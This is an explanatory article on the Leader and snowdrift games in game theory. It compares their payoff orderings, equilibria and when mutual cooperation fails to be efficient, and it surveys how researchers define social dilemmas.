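# The Leader and snowdrift games: when mutual cooperation is not the efficient outcome

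## What are the Leader and snowdrift games?

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. The snowdrift game and the Leader game are two of its smallest models, with two players who each have two possible actions. In both games, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does, and the worst result comes when neither player accommodates the other. The difference is that a player who accommodates alone in snowdrift would do better if the other player accommodated too, while in Leader that player would do worse.

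The difference matters because people who study cooperation usually treat mutual cooperation as the goal. In Leader, both players would gain if one of them stopped cooperating. In some snowdrift games, mutual cooperation is a reasonable result for a single meeting, but two players who meet often would earn more by taking turns cooperating.

### Actions, payoffs and two ideas about outcomes

By convention the two actions are "cooperate" and "defect". Each player picks one without knowing the other's pick. The games are symmetric, meaning that swapping the players changes nothing, so four payoffs describe each game. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

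| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

The letters come from research on the prisoner's dilemma. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) defines R as the reward for mutual cooperation, P as the punishment for mutual defection, T as the temptation to defect and S as the sucker's payoff. These names do not always suit other games. In Leader, for example, the "sucker" gets the second-best payoff of the four.

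A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Finding one requires comparing R with T, the payoffs against a cooperator, and S with P, the payoffs against a defector. A player never chooses between R and S, because both are payoffs for cooperating and the other player's action determines which one the player gets. Leader and snowdrift differ only in the order of R and S, so they have the same Nash equilibria.

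The games differ in which outcomes are efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which extends a classic catalogue of two-by-two games, uses a looser test: an outcome passes if no other outcome is better for both players. The two tests agree when the four payoffs all differ, because then no player is indifferent between two outcomes. An equilibrium can be inefficient. In the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

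### The snowdrift story

EvoLudo, a teaching website on evolutionary games, illustrates the snowdrift game with two drivers on their way home in a blizzard, stopped on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can shovel or stay in the warm car. A driver who stays in the car while the other shovels gets home without working, which is the best payoff, T. If both shovel, both get home and share the work, so R comes second. A driver who shovels alone still gets home but does all the work, so S is lower than R. If neither shovels, both are stuck until spring, which is the worst payoff, P. The ordering is therefore T > R > S > P.

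The story depends on two assumptions. The first is that getting home is worth more than the labour of clearing the entire drift, which puts S above P. If the drift were much bigger, S would fall below P and the story would describe a prisoner's dilemma. The second is that each driver does less work when both dig than when one digs alone. If they got in each other's way so badly that each had to work harder than a lone digger would, R would fall below S and the drivers would be playing Leader.

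The same payoff ordering can arise outside the snowdrift story, wherever someone who provides a good also benefits from it. EvoLudo gives the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to break down the material around them into food. Other cells can eat the food without making the enzyme, but a cell whose neighbours don't make any is better off making it than going without.

### The Leader story

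Two drivers wait on opposite sides of an intersection to enter a busy stream of traffic. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, treats waiting as cooperation and moving in as defection, and ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both move in, they risk a crash, the worst outcome (P, rank 1). If both wait, they waste time and may miss the chance to enter (R, rank 2). If one goes and the other follows, the leader gets the best payoff (T, rank 4) and the follower gets the second best (S, rank 3). The payoffs are therefore ordered T > S > R > P.

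The step that needs defending is S > R, which means that the driver left behind is better off than if both had stayed put. Fort and Sicardi's version of the story, in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games*, makes this easier to see. A small gap opens in a line of passing cars. Either one driver takes it, or both wait for a gap large enough for two. Once the first car has gone, the second needs only another small gap, and small gaps come more often than large ones.

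"Defect" is an odd word for what the first driver does, since pulling out helps the other driver. In Leader, the labels are just names for the two moves, not moral judgements.

### Two equilibria in each game

In both games, T > R, so defecting is the best reply to a cooperator, and S > P, so cooperating is the best reply to a defector. So neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is an equilibrium. Both outcomes with exactly one cooperator are equilibria, because the defector would fall from T to R by switching and the cooperator would fall from S to P. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Any game with T > R and S > P is called an anti-coordination game, and an outcome with exactly one cooperator is called one-sided cooperation.

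The two equilibria are mirror images, and each player prefers the one in which the other cooperates. Georgiou calls such pairs "inherently unstable" for this reason. The phrase could mislead, because once the players reach either equilibrium, neither has a reason to change strategy alone. But they lack a way to decide who takes which role, which road signs and the highway code provide in traffic.

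### A running example

In the table, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, and only R changes. The last two columns show how each player's payoff changes if both are cooperating and one switches to defecting.

| R | Ordering | Game | Player who switches | Player who goes on cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | +0.5 | −0.5 |
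| 2.25 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | T > S > R > P | Leader | +2 | +1 |

The equilibria are the same in every row: one player gets 3 and the other gets 2. When R is 2.75, 2.5 or 2.25, a player who switches away from mutual cooperation gains and the other player loses. When R is 1, both players gain from the switch, so mutual cooperation is not Pareto efficient. The border between the two games is at R = 2, where R equals S. The three snowdrift rows differ in whether the switcher's gain is smaller than, equal to or larger than the other player's loss, or equivalently, whether S + T is less than, equal to or greater than 2R.

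Studies commonly explore these games by varying R alone. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), for example, fixes T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0 and varies R from 1 to 5. Since R is never below S in that range, the study doesn't include Leader games.

### Twelve symmetric games and four archetypes

Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders, but these orders give only 12 distinct symmetric games. Swapping the names of the two actions swaps R with P and S with T without changing the game, so each order has a counterpart that describes the same game. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) accordingly counts two games as strategically equivalent when renaming actions or players turns one into the other. Hauert picks one order from each pair by requiring R > P.

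Most of the 12 games pose little difficulty. Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, dismissed eight as trivial, saying that both players like the same outcome best. That is true of only six of them, those where R is the highest payoff. In the other two, one of which is called Deadlock (T > P > R > S), the players have different favorite outcomes. These two are still easy to solve because each player has an action that is better whatever the other does, and the result is efficient. *How individuals learn to take turns* offers a better criterion, which sets aside any game with a uniquely Pareto-efficient equilibrium. This covers all eight games if it means that exactly one of a game's equilibria is efficient.

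The remaining four are Rapoport's archetypes. He started from what he called the natural outcome, in which each player chooses the action with the higher worst-case payoff, and asked what happens when one player shifts away from it.

| Archetype | Ordering | Natural outcome | Player who shifts | Other player | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | T > R > S > P | Both cooperate | Gains | Loses | Snowdrift, Chicken, Hawk-Dove |
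| Leader | T > S > R > P | Both cooperate | Gains more | Gains less | Leader |
| Hero | S > T > R > P | Both cooperate | Gains less | Gains more | Hero, Battle of the Sexes |
| Martyr | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Loses | Gains | Prisoner's dilemma |

An exploiter, a leader and a hero all gain by shifting alone, but they have reason to hesitate because if both players shift, both get P, the worst payoff in the game. A martyr, by contrast, loses by shifting alone, but both players gain if both shift. In the running example, the player who defects at R = 2.25 is an exploiter, gaining 0.75 while the other player loses 0.25. At R = 1, the same move makes that player a leader.

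Fort and Sicardi link the four games by changing one payoff at a time. Lowering P, the payoff for mutual defection, below S turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken. Lowering R below S as well turns Chicken into Leader, and then raising S above T turns Leader into Hero.

### Why Hero appears in two forms

Hero is the one archetype in which a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector. Under Rapoport's ordering, S > T > R > P, the hero is the player who abandons mutual cooperation, earning T and giving the other player the larger payoff S. Fort and Sicardi instead describe the hero as a player who cooperates with someone who does not. That does not fit the ordering they print, in which the lone cooperator gets the highest payoff. It would fit if the action labels were swapped, because the ordering would then be T > S > P > R and the lone cooperator would get the second-highest payoff.

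Georgiou gives both orderings, a page apart. His list of games has S > T > R > P. His payoff table for the same game, in which a married couple chooses an evening out, uses C for conceding to the other's preference, and its payoffs follow T > S > P > R. The two orderings describe the same game with the labels C and D swapped.

Whether such a couple has to match or mismatch also depends on how the actions are labelled. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, use a version in which one person prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky, but both want above all to go together. They must choose the same action if the options are "Bach" and "Stravinsky", but opposite actions if the options are "insist" and "accommodate", because they meet only when one insists and the other accommodates. If insisting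 counts as defection, the game is Hero rather than Leader, since it is better to sit alone at the concert one likes than alone at the one the other person likes.

Sources use the name "Battle of the Sexes" inconsistently. Georgiou reserves it for Hero, while Böörs and colleagues describe both Leader and Hero as symmetric versions of it. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, biologists use the name for a completely different game, one resembling Matching Pennies.

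### What "snowdrift" covers

Snowdrift, Chicken and Hawk-Dove are three stories for games with the same payoff ordering. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or keep going (defect). A driver does best by keeping going while the other swerves, next best if both swerve, worse by swerving alone, and worst if they crash. In Hawk-Dove, animals compete for a resource; doves only bluff, and hawks will fight until someone is hurt. *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats the three as mathematically equivalent. Biologists tend to say Hawk-Dove and political scientists Chicken, but EvoLudo prefers the snowdrift version because the other two have no natural interpretation in terms of cooperation.

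Leader has a different ordering and occupies a different region on maps of the 12 games. The usual map sets R = 1 and P = 0, so each game is a point with coordinates S and T. In *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, Chicken is the region where 0 < S < 1 < T, Leader is the region where 1 < S < T, and Battle of the Sexes is the region where 1 < T < S. EvoLudo draws the same map and labels snowdrift as region 2 and Leader, which is next to it, as region 3.

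Confusion arises when papers use the name of one region for the whole quadrant. Some papers on evolving populations call every game with T > 1 and S > 0 "Hawk-Dove" or "snowdrift", with no upper limit on S. They have some reason to group these games, because best replies are the same throughout the quadrant, and Hauert shows that cooperators and defectors also coexist throughout it in a large population whose members meet at random. But the quadrant also includes Leader and Hero. The running example with R = 1 needs no rescaling to go on this map, and it lies in the quadrant at S = 2 and T = 3. The broad usage therefore makes it a snowdrift game, even though a lone cooperator would earn less if the other player also cooperated.

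The meaning of "anti-coordination" also varies. Unakafov and colleagues class Hero, Leader and Hawk-Dove together as "(anti-)coordination" games. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists snowdrift separately and uses "anti-coordination" only for games in which S and T both exceed R and P, which on the usual map are Leader and Hero. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, also separate these two from Chicken, based on the simpler game each comes from when some payoffs are tied. Leader and Hero come from a game of rivalry over two equilibria, while Chicken belongs to a family with the prisoner's dilemma. Neither grouping is wrong, since Leader is like snowdrift in its best replies and like Hero in the value of mutual cooperation.

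*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) defines "snowdrift" more narrowly. It requires 2R > T + S as well as T > R > S > P, because it is about games in which mutual cooperation is the social optimum. Of the three snowdrift games in the running example, only the one with R = 2.75 would qualify.

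## When is mutual cooperation inefficient?

Mutual cooperation is inefficient if the players could have done better, which depends on the outcomes available to them. Two strangers who meet once and cannot talk have only the four outcomes in the payoff table, so mutual cooperation is inefficient for them if S > R. Two people who can toss a coin together, or who will meet again, can also share the better and worse roles, so for them it is inefficient if S + T > 2R. The same condition applies to an outsider who looks only at the total payoff, though the outsider may prefer an outcome that one of the players would refuse.

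### Comparing single outcomes

Only one-sided cooperation can improve on mutual cooperation, because mutual defection gives both players P, which is below R in both games. If one player defects, the defector's payoff goes from R to T and the cooperator's from R to S. Since T > R, one-sided cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual cooperation if and only if S ≥ R.

Leader always meets this condition and snowdrift never does. On the border between them, at R = 2 in the running example, one-sided cooperation still dominates because the defector gains and the cooperator's payoff stays the same.

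The size of T makes no difference here. With S = 2 and R = 2.25, mutual cooperation would remain efficient among the four outcomes even if the defector's payoff were 1,000, because the lone cooperator would still get 0.25 points less than under mutual cooperation.

### Tossing a coin or taking turns

Suppose a fair coin decides who defects, or the players swap roles every round. Each player gets T half the time and S half the time, for an average of (S + T)/2, which is more than R exactly when S + T > 2R. In the running example the average is 2.5, which is higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation when R is 1 or 2.25, equal to it when R is 2.5, and lower when R is 2.75.

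So the inequality is enough to make mutual cooperation inefficient. To show that it is also necessary, we have to rule out every other mixture of outcomes. Let a be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, b and c the shares in which only player 1 or only player 2 does, and d the share in which both defect. The two players' average payoffs add up to

2aR + (b + c)(S + T) + 2dP.

If S + T is no more than 2R, this total cannot exceed 2R, because the four shares add up to 1 and P is below R. A mixture that dominated mutual cooperation would give one player more than R and the other at least R, for a total above 2R, so no such mixture exists. The same argument works for a single meeting if we read the shares as probabilities.

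Both players can do better by taking turns than by always cooperating, even if the turns are uneven. If player 1 defects alone in a share q of the rounds and cooperates alone in the rest, player 1 averages qT + (1 − q)S, which is more than R when q is above (R − S)/(T − S). Player 2 gains when q is below (T − R)/(T − S). At R = 2.25 these limits are 1/4 and 3/4, so both players gain as long as each defects alone in more than a quarter of the rounds. As R rises, the range narrows towards an even split, and it vanishes at R = 2.5. In Leader, where R is below 2, the range includes every split, even the one in which the same player cooperates alone every time.

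| R | Game | Lone cooperator's payoff minus R | Turn-taking average minus R | Shares of the better role that leave both players better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | Snowdrift | −0.75 | −0.25 | None |
| 2.5 | Snowdrift | −0.5 | 0 | None |
| 2.25 | Snowdrift | −0.25 | +0.25 | Between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| 1 | Leader | +1 | +1.5 | Any |

These averages count every round equally. Players who care less about later rounds also have to consider who defects first, which affects how stable turn-taking is between repeated partners.

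### How the two conditions are related

Every Leader game has T > R and S > R, so S + T > 2R and the total-payoff condition holds. The converse is false, because some snowdrift games also meet the condition. With T = 3 and S = 2, the condition holds whenever R is below 2.5, while S > R holds only when R is below 2. At R = 2.25, for example, S + T is 5 and 2R is 4.5, but S is below R. When R is between 2 and 2.5, the game is a snowdrift game in which players do better by taking turns than by both cooperating, although neither would accept being the lone cooperator every time.

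Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the usual map of these games, with R = 1 and P = 0, but writes S as u and T as 1 + v. The condition S + T > 2R then becomes u + v > 1. Games with positive u and v include all of snowdrift. Among them, mutual cooperation gives the highest average payoff only in the small triangle where u + v < 1, and alternation gives a higher average payoff in every game above that line. The running example with R = 2.75 falls inside the triangle, at about u = 0.73 and v = 0.09. The triangle's size doesn't show how often such games occur in life, but it does show that the ordering T > R > S > P gives no reason to presume that mutual cooperation is best.

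### The payoff region

If we plot player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the four outcomes become the points (R, R), (S, T), (T, S) and (P, P), and mixtures of outcomes fill the area between them. In the running example, the points (0, 0) for mutual defection and (2, 3) and (3, 2) for one-sided cooperation stay fixed and form a triangle. Along its outer edge, from (2, 3) to (3, 2), the two payoffs add up to 5. The midpoint of that edge, (2.5, 2.5), is what the players get on average by taking turns.

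Only (R, R) moves, up or down the diagonal. At R = 2.75 it lies beyond the edge and forms a fourth corner, so the region is a quadrilateral and no point in it is better for both players than (R, R). At R = 2.5 it sits at the midpoint of the edge. At R = 2.25 it is just inside the triangle. Points in the middle part of the edge are then better for both players, but the corners at its ends are not, since each gives one player only 2. At R = 1 the point is deep inside the triangle, and both of those corners lie above it and to its right, so they are also better for both players.

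Reaching the outer edge takes coordination, because the players must avoid both defecting in the same round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), which draws the same region for the prisoner's dilemma, asks what happens if the players randomise privately instead. Even then both can sometimes do better than under mutual cooperation. If each cooperates with probability p, independently of the other, each expects

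p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

Mutual cooperation pays more than this by

(1 − p)[(1 − p)(R − P) + p(2R − S − T)].

When 2R is at least S + T, this difference is never negative, so the players cannot gain by randomising privately. When S + T exceeds 2R, the last term is negative, and for p close enough to 1 it outweighs the term before it, making the difference negative. So the same inequality applies with or without a shared coin.

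The gain over mutual cooperation is much smaller when the players can't coordinate and each cooperates independently with probability p. *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) gives a formula for the best p. At R = 2.25, the best p is 10/11, and each player expects about 2.27, compared with 2.25 from mutual cooperation and 2.5 from taking turns. At R = 1, the best p is 5/8, and each player expects about 1.56. Both payoffs are lower than those from taking turns because the players sometimes make the same choice.

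### A larger total is not always a gain for both

One-sided cooperation gives the two players S + T in total, mutual cooperation gives 2R, and mutual defection gives 2P. Stark calls the outcome with the largest total the system optimum, which is one-sided cooperation when S + T exceeds both 2R and 2P. In snowdrift and Leader, P is the lowest payoff, so S + T always exceeds 2P and the condition reduces to S + T > 2R. Turn-taking gives each player more than mutual cooperation under the same condition, because each player then averages (S + T)/2 per round.

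But a larger total does not necessarily benefit both players. At R = 2.25, suppose the same player cooperates alone for 100 rounds. The pair earns 500 points, compared with 450 under mutual cooperation. The cooperator earns 200 instead of 225, and the partner earns 300 instead of 225. The partner's 75-point gain consists of the 50-point increase in the total and the 25 points the cooperator loses.

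The partner could make up the loss with a payment. Any amount between 0.25 and 0.75 a round would leave both players better off than mutual cooperation, provided that payoffs can be transferred, which is possible with money but not with a place in traffic. Taking turns needs no payments because the players exchange roles instead. Stark similarly points out that the system optimum comes at the cooperators' expense in a single meeting, but that turn-taking over repeated meetings gives both players the same average payoff.

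*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), which studies agents choosing whether to explore or stay with what they have, calls a dilemma "collective" if some alternative has a larger total payoff, and "Pareto" if that alternative also gives each agent more. In these terms, moving from mutual to one-sided cooperation is only a collective improvement at R = 2.25, but a Pareto improvement at R = 1.

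### One-sided cooperation is efficient in any case

Mutual cooperation is inefficient when S + T > 2R and efficient otherwise. One-sided cooperation is Pareto efficient in both cases, provided that T is the unique highest payoff, because any other outcome, or any mixture with other outcomes, would give the defector less than T.

Pareto efficiency is a weak criterion, because an efficient outcome can have a smaller total payoff than another outcome and divide it very unequally. The prisoner's dilemma shows this most clearly. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which S + T is less than 2R. Every outcome except mutual defection is nevertheless efficient. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, but any change that helps that player leaves the defector worse off.

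The same point corrects the claim in Stark that Chicken has "only Pareto-dominated equilibria". Chicken, or snowdrift, has two one-sided equilibria, which are both efficient, and a mixed equilibrium, which is not. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) works through a case with T = 4, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, which is better for both than the 4/3 they get in the mixed equilibrium. But it does not dominate the one-sided equilibria, which pay one player 4 and the other 1. Taking turns at these two equilibria would give each player an average of 2.5, because S + T is 5 while 2R is only 4.

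### What the payoffs have to measure

Checking whether S > R requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Checking whether S + T > 2R usually requires cardinal payoffs, meaning payoffs whose differences can be compared in size, because the inequality is equivalent to T − R > R − S. In the running example, the games with R = 2.75, 2.5 and 2.25 rank the outcomes in the same order, but turn-taking is worse than mutual cooperation in the first, equal to it in the second and better in the third. Leader is an exception because its ranking alone guarantees that S + T > 2R.

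The route choice game in *How individuals learn to take turns* shows how replacing payoffs with ranks can hide the benefit of alternating. Two drivers each choose between a freeway and a side road. Both get 0 if they share the freeway and −200 if they share the side road. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the other gets −100. Sharing the freeway is the equilibrium, but by alternating they would average 100 each. With ranks from 4 down to 1 in place of the payoffs, sharing the freeway is worth 3 and alternating between 4 and 2 also averages 3, so there is no longer a reason to alternate. Ranks have the same effect on snowdrift games, putting all of them on the line S + T = 2R.

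The payoffs in the inequality have to measure the quantity whose average each player wants to maximize. Suppose that 3, 2.5 and 2 are dollars, and that each player values money at its square root. In dollars, a coin toss between 3 and 2 has the same average as a sure 2.5. In value, the toss averages about 1.573 and the sure amount is worth about 1.581, so both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect whether the inequality holds.

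Cardinal payoffs do not have to be comparable between people. A player who considers taking turns weighs only their own T and S against their own R. The sum does require payoffs to be comparable between players, since it adds one player's T to the other's S. The two tests agree only because both players' payoffs are on the same scale.

The two criteria can give different results. Suppose we multiply player 2's payoffs by 10 in the game with R = 2.75, as if measuring them in smaller units. Mutual cooperation now totals 2.75 + 27.5 = 30.25, which is less than the total of 2 + 30 = 32 when player 2 defects alone. But only the units have changed, so there is still no way of taking turns that both players would prefer to mutual cooperation.

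The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test that avoids this problem. With subscripts for the two players, mutual cooperation is efficient in a prisoner's dilemma when

(T₁ − R₁)(T₂ − R₂) ≤ (R₁ − S₁)(R₂ − S₂).

The test works equally well for snowdrift, where R also exceeds S. It follows from the limits on uneven turns. When the inequality fails, some division of the roles leaves both players better off than mutual cooperation does. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 10 multiplies both sides of the inequality by 10, so the result doesn't change. When the players' payoffs match, the test reduces to R ≥ (S + T)/2. The encyclopedia calls a prisoner's dilemma that passes it "pure", a term that goes back to *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Kuhn and Moresi, 1995).

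### Is snowdrift a social dilemma?

Definitions of a social dilemma, roughly a conflict between individual and collective interest, are also unsettled. Many researchers include 2R > T + S in the definition to ensure that mutual cooperation is the goal. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Snowdrift has greed without fear, so it qualifies if 2R > T + S. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same conditions. The 2026 paper explains 2R > T + S as a group preference based on total payoffs, while the 2022 paper explains it by comparing mutual cooperation with an even chance of either one-sided outcome.

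Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, impose the condition 2R > T + S on the prisoner's dilemma, Hawk-Dove and the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), although it holds automatically in the stag hunt because R is the highest payoff. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) restricts Chicken so that the excess from exploitation cannot outweigh mutual cooperation. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* describes snowdrift as a social dilemma "when 2R > T + S". It sets T = 5 and S = 1, so R must be above 3. Its snowdrift games therefore do not meet this criterion in the lower half of the range it studies, from R = 1 to R = 3.

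Other definitions have no such condition. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* requires that mutual cooperation beat mutual defection, that a lone defector earn more than a lone cooperator, and that each player always prefer the other to cooperate. Snowdrift always meets these conditions, but Leader fails the third because a cooperator in Leader would rather face a defector. The definition also includes the harmony game, which is hardly a dilemma because each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

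*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* instead defines a social dilemma as a game with at least one equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, and gives snowdrift as an example. The one-sided equilibria are efficient, so the classification depends on the mixed equilibrium. A player who randomises in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both actions, so the equilibrium payoff equals the expected payoff from cooperating, which is a weighted average of R and S. In snowdrift this is below R, so both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In Leader it is below S, so both would prefer either one-sided outcome. Snowdrift and Leader are therefore both social dilemmas if mixed equilibria count, and neither is if they don't. Stark also defines social dilemmas by an inefficient equilibrium, but lists Chicken among them and not Leader, which is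 inconsistent with either reading.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) compares total payoffs instead. It requires the best outcome to have a larger total than the equilibrium, and acknowledges that this assumes a single equilibrium. If the comparison is with an equilibrium where only one player cooperates, snowdrift meets this requirement only when 2R > S + T. The paper also gives a version that uses the worst equilibrium, which would include every snowdrift and Leader game. *Translucent Players* (2014) avoids choosing between equilibria by requiring that there be only one, which excludes both games.

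Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, give the most careful reason for keeping snowdrift on the list even when S + T > 2R. For a population in which everyone cooperates with the same probability, they compare the evolutionarily stable probability, meaning that no rare alternative would do better, with the one that gives the highest average payoff. At R = 2.25 the stable probability is 8/11 and the best is 10/11, so people cooperate too little even though full cooperation would be too much.

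In Leader at R = 1, players cooperate with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, but their expected payoff would be highest at 5/8. There is too little cooperation, even though both players gain when one of them abandons mutual cooperation, because players who randomise separately too often both defect. Peña and Nöldeke would count this as a social dilemma, but not as a *cooperative* dilemma, the narrower class that is their main subject. In a cooperative dilemma, a switch to cooperation never hurts the other player, whereas in Leader a lone cooperator's payoff drops from S to R when the partner also starts cooperating.

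| What the definition requires | R = 2.75 | R = 2.5 | R = 2.25 | R = 1 (Leader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R > P, R > S, 2R > S + T, and greed or fear | Yes | No | No | No |
| A larger total than a one-sided equilibrium | Yes | No | No | No |
| R > P, T > S, R > S and T > P | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peña and Nöldeke's cooperative dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An inefficient equilibrium, counting mixed ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
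| A unique equilibrium | No | No | No | No |

A study can use any of these definitions, as long as its measure of success fits the games the definition includes. The two don't match when a study adopts a broad definition but still treats mutual cooperation as the optimum. Nowak finds this mismatch in work by Hübner and colleagues, whose class of social dilemmas includes every game in which both R and T exceed both S and P. The running example with R = 2.25 belongs to that class. A pair that always cooperated in that game would appear to have reached the social optimum with 2.25 each, but they could have averaged 2.5 each by taking turns.

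## Why do textbook snowdrift payoffs give S+T = 2R?

The standard snowdrift payoffs assume that clearing the road takes a fixed amount of work, which two drivers can split without loss. Both drivers get home whether one digs or both do, and the total work is the same either way, so one-sided and mutual cooperation have the same total payoff. The ordering T > R > S > P doesn't require this equality. Mutual cooperation has the larger total if the drivers save effort by working together, while one-sided cooperation can have the larger total if they duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

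### Dividing a fixed amount of work

The snowdrift game comes from Robert Sugden's 1986 work on social norms, and biologists have since used it widely, as Beraldo and Sugden (2015), in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, point out. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give the usual payoffs. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the drift costs c, with b > c > 0. A lone shoveller pays all of c, while two shovellers pay c/2 each:

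T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c, P = 0.

Then S + T = 2b − c = 2R for any b and c. The running example with R = 2.5 is this game with b = 3 and c = 1.

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* states the assumption most plainly. Clearing the road takes one unit of effort in total, which one driver supplies alone or two drivers split equally. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, still divide the cost equally. Changing the benefit doesn't affect the equality. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives each driver b/2 instead of b for getting home, so S + T and 2R both become b − c. Models of larger groups often follow the same rule. In *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024), each of i cooperators pays c/i, so the group's total cost is c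 however many people help.

S + T also equals 2R when c lies between b and 2b. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma rather than a snowdrift game, because a lone shoveller does worse than if nobody shovelled.

### The same game in other units

Dividing every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged, so one parameter can replace b and c. The table shows three ways to do this, with the running example in the last column.

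| Unit | T | R | S | P | Parameter | Payoffs when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1 + r | 1 | 1 − r | 0 | r = c/(2b − c) | 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 1 − ρ/2 | 1 − ρ | 0 | ρ = c/b | 1, 5/6, 2/3, 0 |
| c = 1 | β | β − 1/2 | β − 1 | 0 | β = b/c | 3, 2.5, 2, 0 |

*If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) derives the first form, and *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) uses the second. The papers use the name "cost-to-benefit ratio" for different quantities, r in the first paper and ρ in the second. In the running example, the same game has r = 0.2 and ρ = 1/3.

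The first form makes the equality easiest to see, since 1 + r and 1 − r always add up to 2. On the usual map, with R = 1 and P = 0, raising r from 0 to 1 moves the game along the line S + T = 2. *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (2023) uses this form for its snowdrift game. Any study that varies only r compares games with different costs of cooperation, but in all of them taking turns gives the same average payoff as mutual cooperation.

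### Hawk-Dove and convenient numbers

In Hawk-Dove, the fixed quantity is a prize of value V instead of a job. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, two doves get V/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of V and the dove gets nothing, so S + T = V = 2R. Two hawks fight and get (V − C)/2 each on average, where C is the cost of injury and exceeds V. C affects only P, so it doesn't change the equality. With V = 1 and C = 5, the payoffs T, R, S and P are 1, 0.5, 0 and −2. Adding 2 to each gives the running example at R = 2.5.

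Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, include 2R = S + T in their definition of snowdrift, explaining that "no value is destroyed" when a player defects against a cooperator. They use T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which are the shovelling payoffs with b = 5 and c = 4. Swapping the values of S and P in Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments gives the same payoffs and raises S + T from 5 to 6, which equals 2R.

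The equality means that R is halfway between S and T, so evenly spaced payoffs, such as the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, always satisfy it. According to Electowiki's *Snowdrift game*, an experiment by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues used monetary payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, which are also evenly spaced.

### A second cooperator adds nothing to the total

When S + T = 2R, a player who joins a lone cooperator loses exactly as much as the cooperator gains. With R = 2.5, the pair gets 5 in total if at least one of them cooperates and 0 if neither does. These payoffs therefore can't show whether people should all help or take turns, because both give the same average payoff.

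*Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), presents a Chicken game in which T is 10 and S is 6. Players who agree on who will act, with an even chance of either role, expect 8 each. Players who randomise separately expect 7.33, because they both defect one time in nine. Each therefore cooperates with probability 2/3, so 7.33 must equal (2/3)R + (1/3)6, which gives R = 8. The example shows that coordination beats separate randomising, but with these payoffs coordination is exactly as good as having both players act.

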